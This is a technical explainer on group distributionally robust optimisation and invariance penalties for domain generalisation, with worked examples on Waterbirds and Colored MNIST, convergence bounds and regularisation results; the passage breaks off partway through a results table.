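# Group distributionally robust optimisation and invariance penalties as methods of domain generalisation

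## Spurious correlations, groups and environments

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine learning model on data from some sources so that it keeps working on data from others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a training method that minimises a model's loss on the worst of several groups of training data, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss. Invariance penalties are terms added to the average loss that grow when the relation between the model's output and the correct answer differs between data sources. The best-known methods that use them are invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx).

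Researchers use both group distributionally robust optimisation and invariance penalties to keep a model from relying on cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Both methods need labels recording which group or source each training example belongs to, and the protection they give depends heavily on what those labels contain.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities study reliance on spurious correlations under different names and mostly cite only their own work. These names include shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading other signals. One of the paper's examples is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on the markers each hospital leaves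 on its images, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

### Risk and the pull of the shortcut

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, such as an image, and predicts a label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ gives each prediction a number, larger for worse predictions. The risk of the classifier on a distribution of data $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

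We cannot compute this risk exactly because we have only a sample from $P$. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), therefore minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. With enough data, this average is close to the risk, but only on the distribution that the sample came from.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use photographs of cows and camels to illustrate the problem. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is a core feature because its relation to the label stays the same across all relevant data. The landscape is a spurious attribute, an input property that predicts the label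 in training but may not do so later. Nothing in a single pooled dataset distinguishes the two. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

A hypothetical example shows why ERM favours the landscape. Suppose classifier A relies mostly on landscape and classifier B relies on shape. Shape is harder to recognise, so B misclassifies one picture in ten in every landscape.

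| Group | Images | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 500 | 490 (98%) | 450 (90%) |
| Camel on sand | 450 | 441 (98%) | 405 (90%) |
| Cow on sand | 30 | 9 (30%) | 27 (90%) |
| Camel on grass | 20 | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) |

A classifies 76 more images correctly than B in the two common groups and 26 fewer in the two rare ones. If every error counts equally, ERM selects A. The average accuracy of 95% does not show that A misclassifies most cows on sand.

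Worst-group accuracy exposes this. It is the test accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, so 30% for A and 90% for B. It also bounds how far accuracy can fall if the mix of groups changes. If all four groups were equally common, A's overall accuracy would fall to 69% and B's would stay at 90%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe worst-group accuracy as the field's gold standard in *Change is Hard*, but found that it trades off against other measures, such as precision on the worst class.

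### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the image dataset that most of this literature uses. They cut birds out along their outlines from one collection of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background.

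The training set has 4,795 images. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the images correctly, or 95%.

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on these images with ERM, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average can be high despite the low worst-group accuracy because the smallest group is 1.2% of the training data, and a 40% error rate on a group with that weight lowers the average by only half a percentage point.

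Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets to measure accuracy on the small groups more precisely. An accuracy near 60% has a standard error of between six and seven points when measured on 56 images, but only about two points when measured on the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set. Because the test set's make-up differs from the training set's, they weighted the group accuracies by their training proportions to get the average. They warn that a real project would usually have a validation set as skewed as its training data, which would make choosing settings harder. *MaskTune* (2022) points out that some images labelled "landbird" contain both kinds of bird, and provides a corrected version of the dataset.

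A perfect bird recogniser would have had a lower average loss than any background rule, so the averages in the cow-and-camel table don't fully explain why the network did not learn to recognise birds. A large network can reach zero training error by using the background and memorising the 240 exceptions, or by using the bird and memorising the images in which the bird is hard to recognise. The theory and simulations in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) suggest that training favours whichever solution needs less memorising. The network relies on the background when the matching groups are large enough and the background is a cleaner signal than the bird. What it has memorised about 56 particular waterbirds then does not help it classify a new one.

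### Colored MNIST

The second running example comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who made it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built three environments, that is, three sets of data with a distribution each, two for training and one for testing. The recipe for each image has three steps:

1. Assign a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
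2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit to match the final label (green for 0, red for 1), but swap the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second, and 0.9 in the test environment.

The label agrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time in every environment. It agrees with the colour 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment.

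A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same kind of network could learn the shape, since it reached 73.0% at test when they trained it on grey digits, close to the 75% ceiling that the label flips impose.

ERM learns the shortcut here for a different reason than in Waterbirds. When the two training environments are pooled in equal parts, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. Where the two disagree, colour is right about two times in three. Colour is therefore the better predictor on the training distribution, and neither more data of the same kind nor a smaller network would make ERM favour shape.

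Both datasets are artificial. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that such clean constructions allow controlled experiments. But they caution that robustness to a synthetic shift may not carry over to the shifts that deployed systems encounter.

### New mixtures and new environments

Two different things can happen to the data between training and test, and people often run them together. Koh and colleagues separate them with one piece of notation. Let the data come from a number of domains, each with its own fixed distribution $P_d$. The training distribution is a mixture of them, and so is the test distribution, with different weights:

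$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also appears in the training data, and only the proportions change. In one example from *WILDS*, a classifier of toxic online comments has to work for comments about each of several demographic groups, some of them rare in training. The usual aim is low error on the domain where the model does worst.

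In strict domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in the training data. For example, a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from some hospitals has to work on slides from another. The usual aim is a low average error on the new domain, and success depends on that domain resembling the training domains in some way that the model can learn.

The distinction between domain generalisation and subpopulation shift is not always clear. A domain may appear only rarely in training, and one *WILDS* dataset of satellite images tests on new years and on familiar regions in new proportions. Definitions of subpopulation shift also vary. Yang and colleagues count four basic shifts as subpopulation shift: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance, and "attribute generalization", in which test examples have attributes that never occurred in training. The *WILDS* definition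 excludes attribute generalization, because reweighting the training data cannot produce it.

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a gap arises. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set held 500 factual questions, which call for search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for code. In one run, every factual question began with a tag resembling a web-index reference. When school mathematics problems later carried the same tag, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was similar with the tag (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), so checking only the final answers would have missed the change in tool use. Training had covered only two of the four combinations of task and tag. It included no mathematics problems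 with the tag, so no method could have minimised a training loss on that group.

### Two ways to form groups

Whether a shift counts as a new mixture depends on how one divides the data. Attribute groups are the combinations of the label and a known spurious attribute, which gives four groups in Waterbirds. Environment groups are whole training environments. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) treats the two Waterbirds backgrounds as two environments and notes that this differs from the original dataset's four groups.

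The worst error rate of the rule that looks only at the background depends heavily on how the images are divided. When they are divided by environment, the rule is wrong on 184 of the 1,241 images with water backgrounds and 56 of the 3,554 with land backgrounds, so its worst error rate is about 15%. When they are divided by label and attribute, it is wrong on every image in two of the four groups, so its worst error rate is 100%.

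In Colored MNIST the choice of groups changes which model looks best. Counting the two labels as equally common, the environments have this composition:

| Attribute group | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0, green | 40% | 45% | 5% |
| Label 1, red | 40% | 45% | 5% |
| Label 0, red | 10% | 5% | 45% |
| Label 1, green | 10% | 5% | 45% |

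Within each row, the digits have the same distribution in every environment, so the test environment is a new mixture of the attribute groups seen in training. If the groups are instead the training environments, no mixture of them matches the test environment, because colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time in any mixture of the two, compared with 10% in the test environment.

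Whether a rule that follows colour or a rule that follows shape has the lower worst-group error depends on how the groups are defined. With environment groups, the colour rule has a worst-group error of 20% and the shape rule 25%, so the colour rule is better by this measure. With attribute groups, the shape rule is much better, because its error is 25% in all four groups while the colour rule's is 100% in the two mismatched groups.

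To define groups by a spurious attribute, somebody must know the attribute in advance and record it for every training example. Environment labels are often easier to collect, since a note of the hospital or the camera may be enough. They can also reveal which correlations are unstable. In Colored MNIST, the reliability of colour changes from 80% to 90% between the two training environments, while that of shape stays at 75%. Invariance penalties use such differences, but this information is easily lost. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original MNIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and that the people who prepared the standard version shuffled them together so that the training and test sets would match.

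## The worst-group objective and its algorithm

Group DRO belongs to a family of methods called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, trace back to a 1958 paper by Scarf. A DRO method starts from a set of distributions that the test data might follow, the uncertainty set, and looks for the model with the lowest risk on the worst of them. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal{Q}$ for the uncertainty set. The problem is then

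$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

If the test distribution belongs to $\mathcal{Q}$, the test risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk over $\mathcal{Q}$. DRO gives no guarantee for distributions outside the set. Enlarging $\mathcal{Q}$ covers more cases but also raises the worst-case risk, and past some point the method optimises for distributions that will never occur.

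### Why a ball around the training data is too pessimistic

An obvious uncertainty set is a ball of all distributions within a fixed distance of the training distribution $P$. Many DRO methods measure this distance with an f-divergence, $\mathbb{E}_P[\phi(Q/P)]$, where $Q/P$ is the ratio of the two densities and $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. A distribution in such a ball can only reweight examples that already occur under $P$. But it can change each example's weight separately, which makes the uncertainty set too broad.

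On the 1,000 hypothetical pictures of cows and camels, the landscape classifier A made 50 errors and the shape classifier B made 100. If the test set could be any 200 of these pictures, the worst 200 for A would include all 50 of its errors, for an error rate of 25%. The worst 200 for B would include all 100 of its errors, for a rate of 50%, so A still looks better, as it did on average.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that f-divergence balls have this problem in general. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the model with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the ball is so large that the worst case reaches 100%. Training uses smoother losses, but a model flexible enough to represent any function still learns the best classifier for the training distribution.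 For less flexible models, they also showed that the robust problem behaves like ERM with a steeper loss, which makes it more sensitive to outliers.

Their experiments support this. In one, they merged the classes of a letter-recognition dataset into two, kept the original letters as sub-categories, and measured the error under the worst reweighting of the sub-categories within a fixed ball. ERM had a worst-case error of 52.1%, and DRO with a ball over individual examples did worse, at 60.1%. A version that could only reweight whole sub-categories had a worst-case error of 43.0%, but its average error was 34.2%, compared with 17.5% for ERM.

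A related problem affects language models. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) considers an uncertainty set containing every sufficiently large subpopulation of the training sentences. The worst subpopulation consists of the strangest sentences, so in the paper's six-sentence example, the robust model gives an ungrammatical sentence as much probability as each valid one.

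### Mixtures of groups

Group DRO avoids this by reweighting whole groups. Suppose the training data come from $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. Sagawa and colleagues take the uncertainty set to be all mixtures of them:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g = 1\Big\}$$

This set is infinite, but finding its worst member is easy. Let $R_g(\theta)$ be the model's risk on group $g$. The risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the group risks, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it:

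$$\sum_{g} q_g R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_g q_g \max_h R_h(\theta) \;=\; \max_h R_h(\theta)$$

The mixture that puts all its weight on the worst group reaches this limit. The group DRO objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; R_g(\theta)$$

In the cow-and-camel example, classifier A has its highest error rate, 70%, on cows on sand. Its error rate is 68% on a mixture of 90% cows on sand and 10% camels on grass, and no mixture gives more than 70%.

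Training replaces each $R_g$ with the average loss over the training examples in that group. The method needs group labels only during training, and they are never an input to the model.

This objective does not depend on group size. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, so a model may give up accuracy on a large group to gain some on a small one. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, show this trade-off on synthetic data in which a majority and a minority need different decision boundaries. A linear classifier trained with ERM got 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, while one trained with DRO got 83% and 82% right.

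The set also assumes that each group has the same distribution at test time as in training, and that only the proportions change. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that this assumption often fails for small groups, whose few examples may not represent them well. They enlarge the set by letting each $P_g$ move up to a Wasserstein distance of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so that smaller groups can move further. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to shift examples to turn one distribution into another. Unlike an f-divergence ball around a finite sample, a Wasserstein ball can include distributions with examples that are not in the training set. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives group DRO.

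### Where the objective came from

Statisticians studied a version of this problem before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014) considered linear regression on data whose true coefficients vary, for instance between time periods. They looked for the single set of coefficients that explains the most variance in the worst group.

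One of their examples has two independent predictors. The first always has a coefficient of 1, while the coefficient of the second varies evenly between −4 and 6. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives the second predictor its average coefficient of 1. This works well on average, but wherever that predictor's true coefficient is negative, the predictions are worse than always predicting zero. The maximin solution gives the second predictor a coefficient of 0, so the explained variance is the same everywhere.

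In general, the maximin solution is the point closest to the origin in the convex hull of the possible coefficient vectors (the set of all their weighted averages), with distance measured using the covariance of the predictors. The second predictor drops out because its coefficient can take either sign. If the coefficient varied only between 2 and 6, the closest point would keep it at 2, since the predictor would then help in every group. Similarly, colour predicts the label well in both training environments of Colored MNIST, so taking the worst case over the two gives no reason to drop it.

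Hu and colleagues applied the idea to classification. The user sorts the training examples into categories, assuming that only the proportions of the categories will change. If the categories are the labels, this is label shift. Their uncertainty set restricts the proportions to a ball instead of allowing every mixture. For one choice of divergence and a small enough ball of size $\delta$, the worst-case risk is the average risk plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the category risks. The second term is close to the penalty that V-REx applies to training environments.

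Oren and colleagues used topics as groups. A language model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews (lower is better). When reviews made up only 10% of the training text and news made up the rest, perplexity rose to 43. They sorted the sentences into topics automatically and minimised the loss on the worst mixture of topics, capping how far each topic's share could grow. This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training on the same text.

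They also ran into a difficulty that affects group DRO generally, which is that some groups are harder than others for any model. Long news stories are less predictable than restaurant reviews, so the plain loss made training concentrate almost entirely on news. Their remedy was to subtract from each topic's loss an estimate of how unpredictable the topic is. The general form of this correction is

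$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big(R_g(\theta) - r_g\big)$$

where $r_g$ is a baseline for group $g$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's criterion has this form too, with the error of always predicting zero as the baseline. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group of images from bad cameras. Without a baseline, the method may accept large losses on every other group for a small gain on this one. They suggest setting $r_g$ to the lowest risk that the same kind of model can reach when trained for that group alone. No DRO solution can do better than this on any group, so if these separately trained models are not good enough, DRO won't help.

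Soma and colleagues describe another option, capping the weight that any one group can receive. A cap of $1/k$ turns the objective into the average risk of the $k$ worst groups, so a single outlier group can no longer determine the objective alone.

Sagawa and colleagues took the objective to large neural network classifiers, using attribute groups. They also wrote a training algorithm for it.

### The online algorithm

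Computing every group's risk before every update would be too slow on a large dataset. Sagawa and colleagues instead go back to the mixture form of the objective,

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(\theta)$$

and adjust the weights $q$ and the parameters $\theta$ together, a little at a time. The weights start out equal. Each update has four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
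2. Compute the loss on this example and raise the group's weight: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the parameters change.

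Here are three updates for the cow-and-camel groups, using invented losses and a step size $\eta_q$ of 0.5, which is large enough to make the changes easy to see.

| Update | Group drawn | Loss | Factor | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | Cow on sand | 2.0 | $e^{1.0}=2.72$ | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
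| 2 | Cow on grass | 0.2 | $e^{0.1}=1.11$ | 0.190 | 0.172 | 0.467 | 0.172 |
| 3 | Camel on grass | 1.2 | $e^{0.6}=1.82$ | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.409 | 0.274 |

In the first update, the weight for cow on sand goes from 0.25 to $0.25\times 2.72=0.680$. The four weights then add up to 1.430, and dividing by this sum gives 0.475 for cow on sand and 0.175 for each of the others. The algorithm multiplies the gradient for this picture by 0.475. In the second update, the gradient for the cow on grass is multiplied by only 0.190, so an easy example from a group with little weight changes the model very little.

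Losses are never negative, so a group's weight never falls when the algorithm draws from it. It falls when other groups gain weight, which is how camel on sand went from 0.250 to 0.150 without a single draw. The weights depend on each group's total loss so far, and the ratio of two groups' weights is always $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{difference in total loss})$. After the third update, cow on sand has a total of 2.0 and camel on grass 1.2, so their weights are in the ratio $e^{0.4}=1.49$. A group with high early losses therefore keeps a high weight until the other groups' totals catch up.

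Averaged over the random draw, the gradient step points in the direction of the weighted risk's gradient, $\sum_g q_g \nabla R_g(\theta)$. The algorithm is thus ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a mixture of groups whose weights keep changing. Sagawa and colleagues report that it takes less than 5% longer than standard training. In practice they use small batches rather than single examples.

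The earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues immediately shifted its weight to the topics with the worst average loss so far. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, and it had no proof of convergence. They changed the weights gradually instead, which made a proof possible.

### How fast it converges

The proof covers losses that are convex in $\theta$, which means that the loss curve is bowl-shaped and has no separate valleys. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group risk of the average of the parameters over $T$ updates and the lowest worst-group risk possible. Sagawa and colleagues show that

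$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{10}\;m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{D^2G^2 + M^2\log m}$$

where $D$, $G$ and $M$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of updates. To bring it down to $\varepsilon$, the bound asks for a number of updates proportional to $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the number of groups slightly more than quadruples the work.

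The factor $m$ comes from the uniform sampling. Each group comes up on average only once in $m$ draws, so the observed loss must be multiplied by $m$ to give an unbiased estimate of the group's risk, and this makes the estimate noisy.

Soma and colleagues reduced the dependence on $m$ by sampling groups in proportion to their current weights. A group with a high weight then comes up more often, and the gradient step no longer needs the factor $q_g$. To compensate for rarely drawn groups, the weight update divides the loss by $q_g$:

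$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))}{q_g}\right)$$

They took this rule from EXP3, an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler sees only the payoff of the slot machine just played. A second version with a different update removes a logarithmic factor. They also proved that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ draws.

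*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies a gap in the analysis behind these faster rates. The losses that the algorithm observes depend on its own earlier random choices, and the proof did not handle this dependence properly. The paper gives two methods that achieve nearly the same rate. One draws an example from every group at each update. The other draws a single example per update and uses a bandit algorithm designed for this kind of dependence.

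| Result | Draws needed to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ (convex losses) |
|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | $m^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Soma and colleagues, EXP3 version | $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Soma and colleagues, second version | $m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhang and colleagues, both methods | $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $m/\varepsilon^2$ |

The bound improves by about a factor of four for the four groups of Waterbirds, and the improvement matters more with dozens of groups. Both bounds are upper limits on the work needed, so the older algorithm's weaker bound does not prove that it is slower in practice.

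Later work gets better rates by changing the problem or adding assumptions. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers the case where, for any model, a small set of groups has clearly higher risk than the rest. The term in the sample complexity that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ then depends on the size of that set instead of on $m$. The lower bound still holds because it describes the hardest problems.

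All these results assume an unlimited supply of fresh examples from every group. With a fixed training set, the algorithm must reuse the same examples, but this allows faster optimisation. For $m$ groups with about $n$ examples each, *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) gives an algorithm with complexity $m\sqrt{n\log m}/\varepsilon$, which grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

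The solution found on the training set may still differ from the one that unlimited data would give. For models that are linear in their parameters, Hu and colleagues proved that this difference shrinks at a rate of $N^{-1/4}$ for $N$ training examples, slower than the usual $N^{-1/2}$. Taking a worst case does not necessarily lead to this slower rate. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) proves a rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the problem and $n$ is the sample size, for a variant that mixes only the groups' conditional distributions of the label.

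The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so the convergence bounds do not apply to the networks in the Waterbirds experiments. The evidence for those networks is that the algorithm behaved well when Sagawa and colleagues ran it.

### Is group DRO only reweighting?

The algorithm trains on a weighted mixture of the groups, so ordinary training might work instead if the right weights were fixed at the start.

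For convex losses, suitable weights exist. Proposition 1 of Sagawa and colleagues assumes that the loss is continuous and convex, and that the set of models and the uncertainty set are both convex and compact (closed and bounded). If $\theta^*$ minimises the worst-case risk, then it also minimises the ordinary risk under some distribution $Q^*$ in the uncertainty set. In group DRO, $Q^*$ is a mixture of the groups, so it corresponds to one fixed weight per group. The proof uses the fact that swapping the minimum and the maximum in such problems does not change the result.

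An invented example with one parameter and two groups, whose risks are $R_1=\theta^2$ and $R_2=4(1-\theta)^2$, illustrates these weights. The larger risk is smallest at $\theta=2/3$, where both risks equal 0.44. Minimising $\frac{2}{3}R_1+\frac{1}{3}R_2$ gives the same solution. Equal weights give $\theta=0.8$, where $R_1$ is 0.64.

The weights 2/3 and 1/3 come from the shapes of the two risk curves. They have nothing to do with how many examples each group has, and one cannot read them off before solving the problem. Sagawa and colleagues make this point against the common practice of weighting each group by the inverse of its size, which may or may not land near the right weights. (How well it does in experiments is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

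Proposition 1 also does not guarantee that training with the right weights finds the robust model, because the weighted problem can have other solutions. For example, if $R_1=\theta$ and $R_2=1-\theta$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the robust solution is $\theta=0.5$ and the matching weights are equal. But the equally weighted risk is 0.5 for every $\theta$, so training could return $\theta=0$, where the second group has a risk of 1.

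Without convexity, there may be no weights for which minimising the weighted loss gives the robust solution. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. At the robust solution, the worst-case loss is 0.6. Each point has a low loss at a different parameter value, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, where the other point's loss is 1.0. Suppose the low loss is 0. With equal weights, the average loss at $\theta_1$ is then 0.5, which is lower than the 0.6 at the robust solution. Unequal weights make the weighted loss even lower at either $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. Whatever the weights, minimising the weighted loss therefore gives a model that fails on one of the points.

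Proposition 2 of the IRM paper covers the non-convex case, but it says something weaker. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the worst-case risk over training environments, with optional baselines. They show that under some technical conditions, the minimiser is a stationary point of a weighted sum of the environments' risks, with non-negative weights $\lambda_e$:

$$\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R^e(\theta^*) = 0$$

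Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, later proved this with fewer conditions. They argue that if no weighted average of the gradients at a point were zero, moving in some direction would lower the risk in every environment. This would lower the maximum risk, so the point could not be a minimum.

A stationary point is where the slope is zero, which can be a maximum as well as a minimum, so the proposition and the two-point counterexample are compatible. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with the risks $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny quadratic term. The larger of the two is smallest at $w=0$. The equally weighted average also has zero slope there, but it is at a local maximum, so gradient descent on the average would move away from the robust solution.

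Arjovsky and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from Proposition 2, namely that robust learning over environments would never discover the invariant relation they are after. Their example is a regression problem in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Only the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ holds at test time, when $X_2$ may take any value. Least squares gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first environment, 0.95 in the second and in between for any mixture of the two. The squared loss of a linear model is convex, so Proposition 1 applies and the group DRO solution must also lie in this range. No linear predictor has a lower risk in the noisier environment than in the other, so group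 DRO fits the noisier one, with a coefficient of 0.95. Subtracting the variance of $Y$ as a baseline makes it fit the other environment, with a coefficient of 0.91. Either way, if $X_2$ is set to a million at test time, as in one of the paper's examples, the predictions are off by more than 900,000.

This failure comes more from the choice of groups than from the use of weights. As with colour in Colored MNIST, no mixture of the two training environments breaks the link between $X_2$ and $Y$. Mixtures of attribute groups can break such a link. If the four Waterbirds groups have equal weight, for example, the background carries no information about the type of bird. Proposition 2 also holds for attribute groups, but being a stationary point of some weighted risk is no longer a defect, because some of the available weights remove the shortcut.

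Słowik and Bottou also proved a converse, that any local minimum of a weighted risk is a local minimum of a DRO problem whose baselines $r_g$ are the group risks at that point. Choosing weights and choosing baselines are thus two ways of deciding how much loss to accept on each group. In 2021 they saw no substantial practical difference between running an efficient DRO algorithm and minimising the risk on a well-chosen mixture. Their reason was that these algorithms do not find robust solutions that are local maxima of the weighted risk, as in the tanh example. They suspect that such cases are rare in large networks, though in 2022 they wrote that a definitive statement would need more evidence.

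On this view, the algorithm adds a search for the weights to ordinary reweighting. That search depends on some groups having a higher training loss than others, and these differences disappear when a network fits every training example perfectly.

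## Why the objective needs regularisation

When Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to networks large enough to fit every training example, they found that it usually helped only when combined with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data.

### When the network fits every example

The argument for why group DRO should fail without regularisation has four steps:

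1. An overparameterised network, one with far more parameters than it needs to fit its training set, can classify every training example correctly with a loss near zero.
2. The training loss of each group is then near zero too, since it is an average of these losses.
3. No loss can be negative, so this network nearly minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Neither objective prefers it to any other network that fits the data as well.
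4. The test risk of a group is its training loss plus its generalisation gap, the amount by which its test loss exceeds its training loss. If all the training losses are near zero, groups can differ at test time only in their gaps, which neither objective measures.

The second step holds even for very small groups. If a group makes up a share $p_g$ of the training data, its loss $\hat R_g$ is at most $\hat R / p_g$, where $\hat R$ is the average loss over the whole training set. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so their loss is at most 86 times the average. If the average loss is 0.0001, their loss is below 0.009, but if the average is 0.05, their loss could be as high as 4.3.

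The third step shows that the two objectives have the same minimisers, but not that training finds the same one under both. A large network has many solutions with near-zero loss, and the group weights might still affect which one training reaches.

### What Sagawa and colleagues found

Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used two datasets that have since become standard for this problem. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups, with only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

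MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used negation words in contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore divided the examples into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailed sentences with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

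They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each image dataset and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. They compared ERM with group DRO under three kinds of regularisation:

- Standard: the usual settings, with 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.
- Strong L2 penalty: an added term $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ that discourages large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA.
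- Early stopping: one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT.

The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
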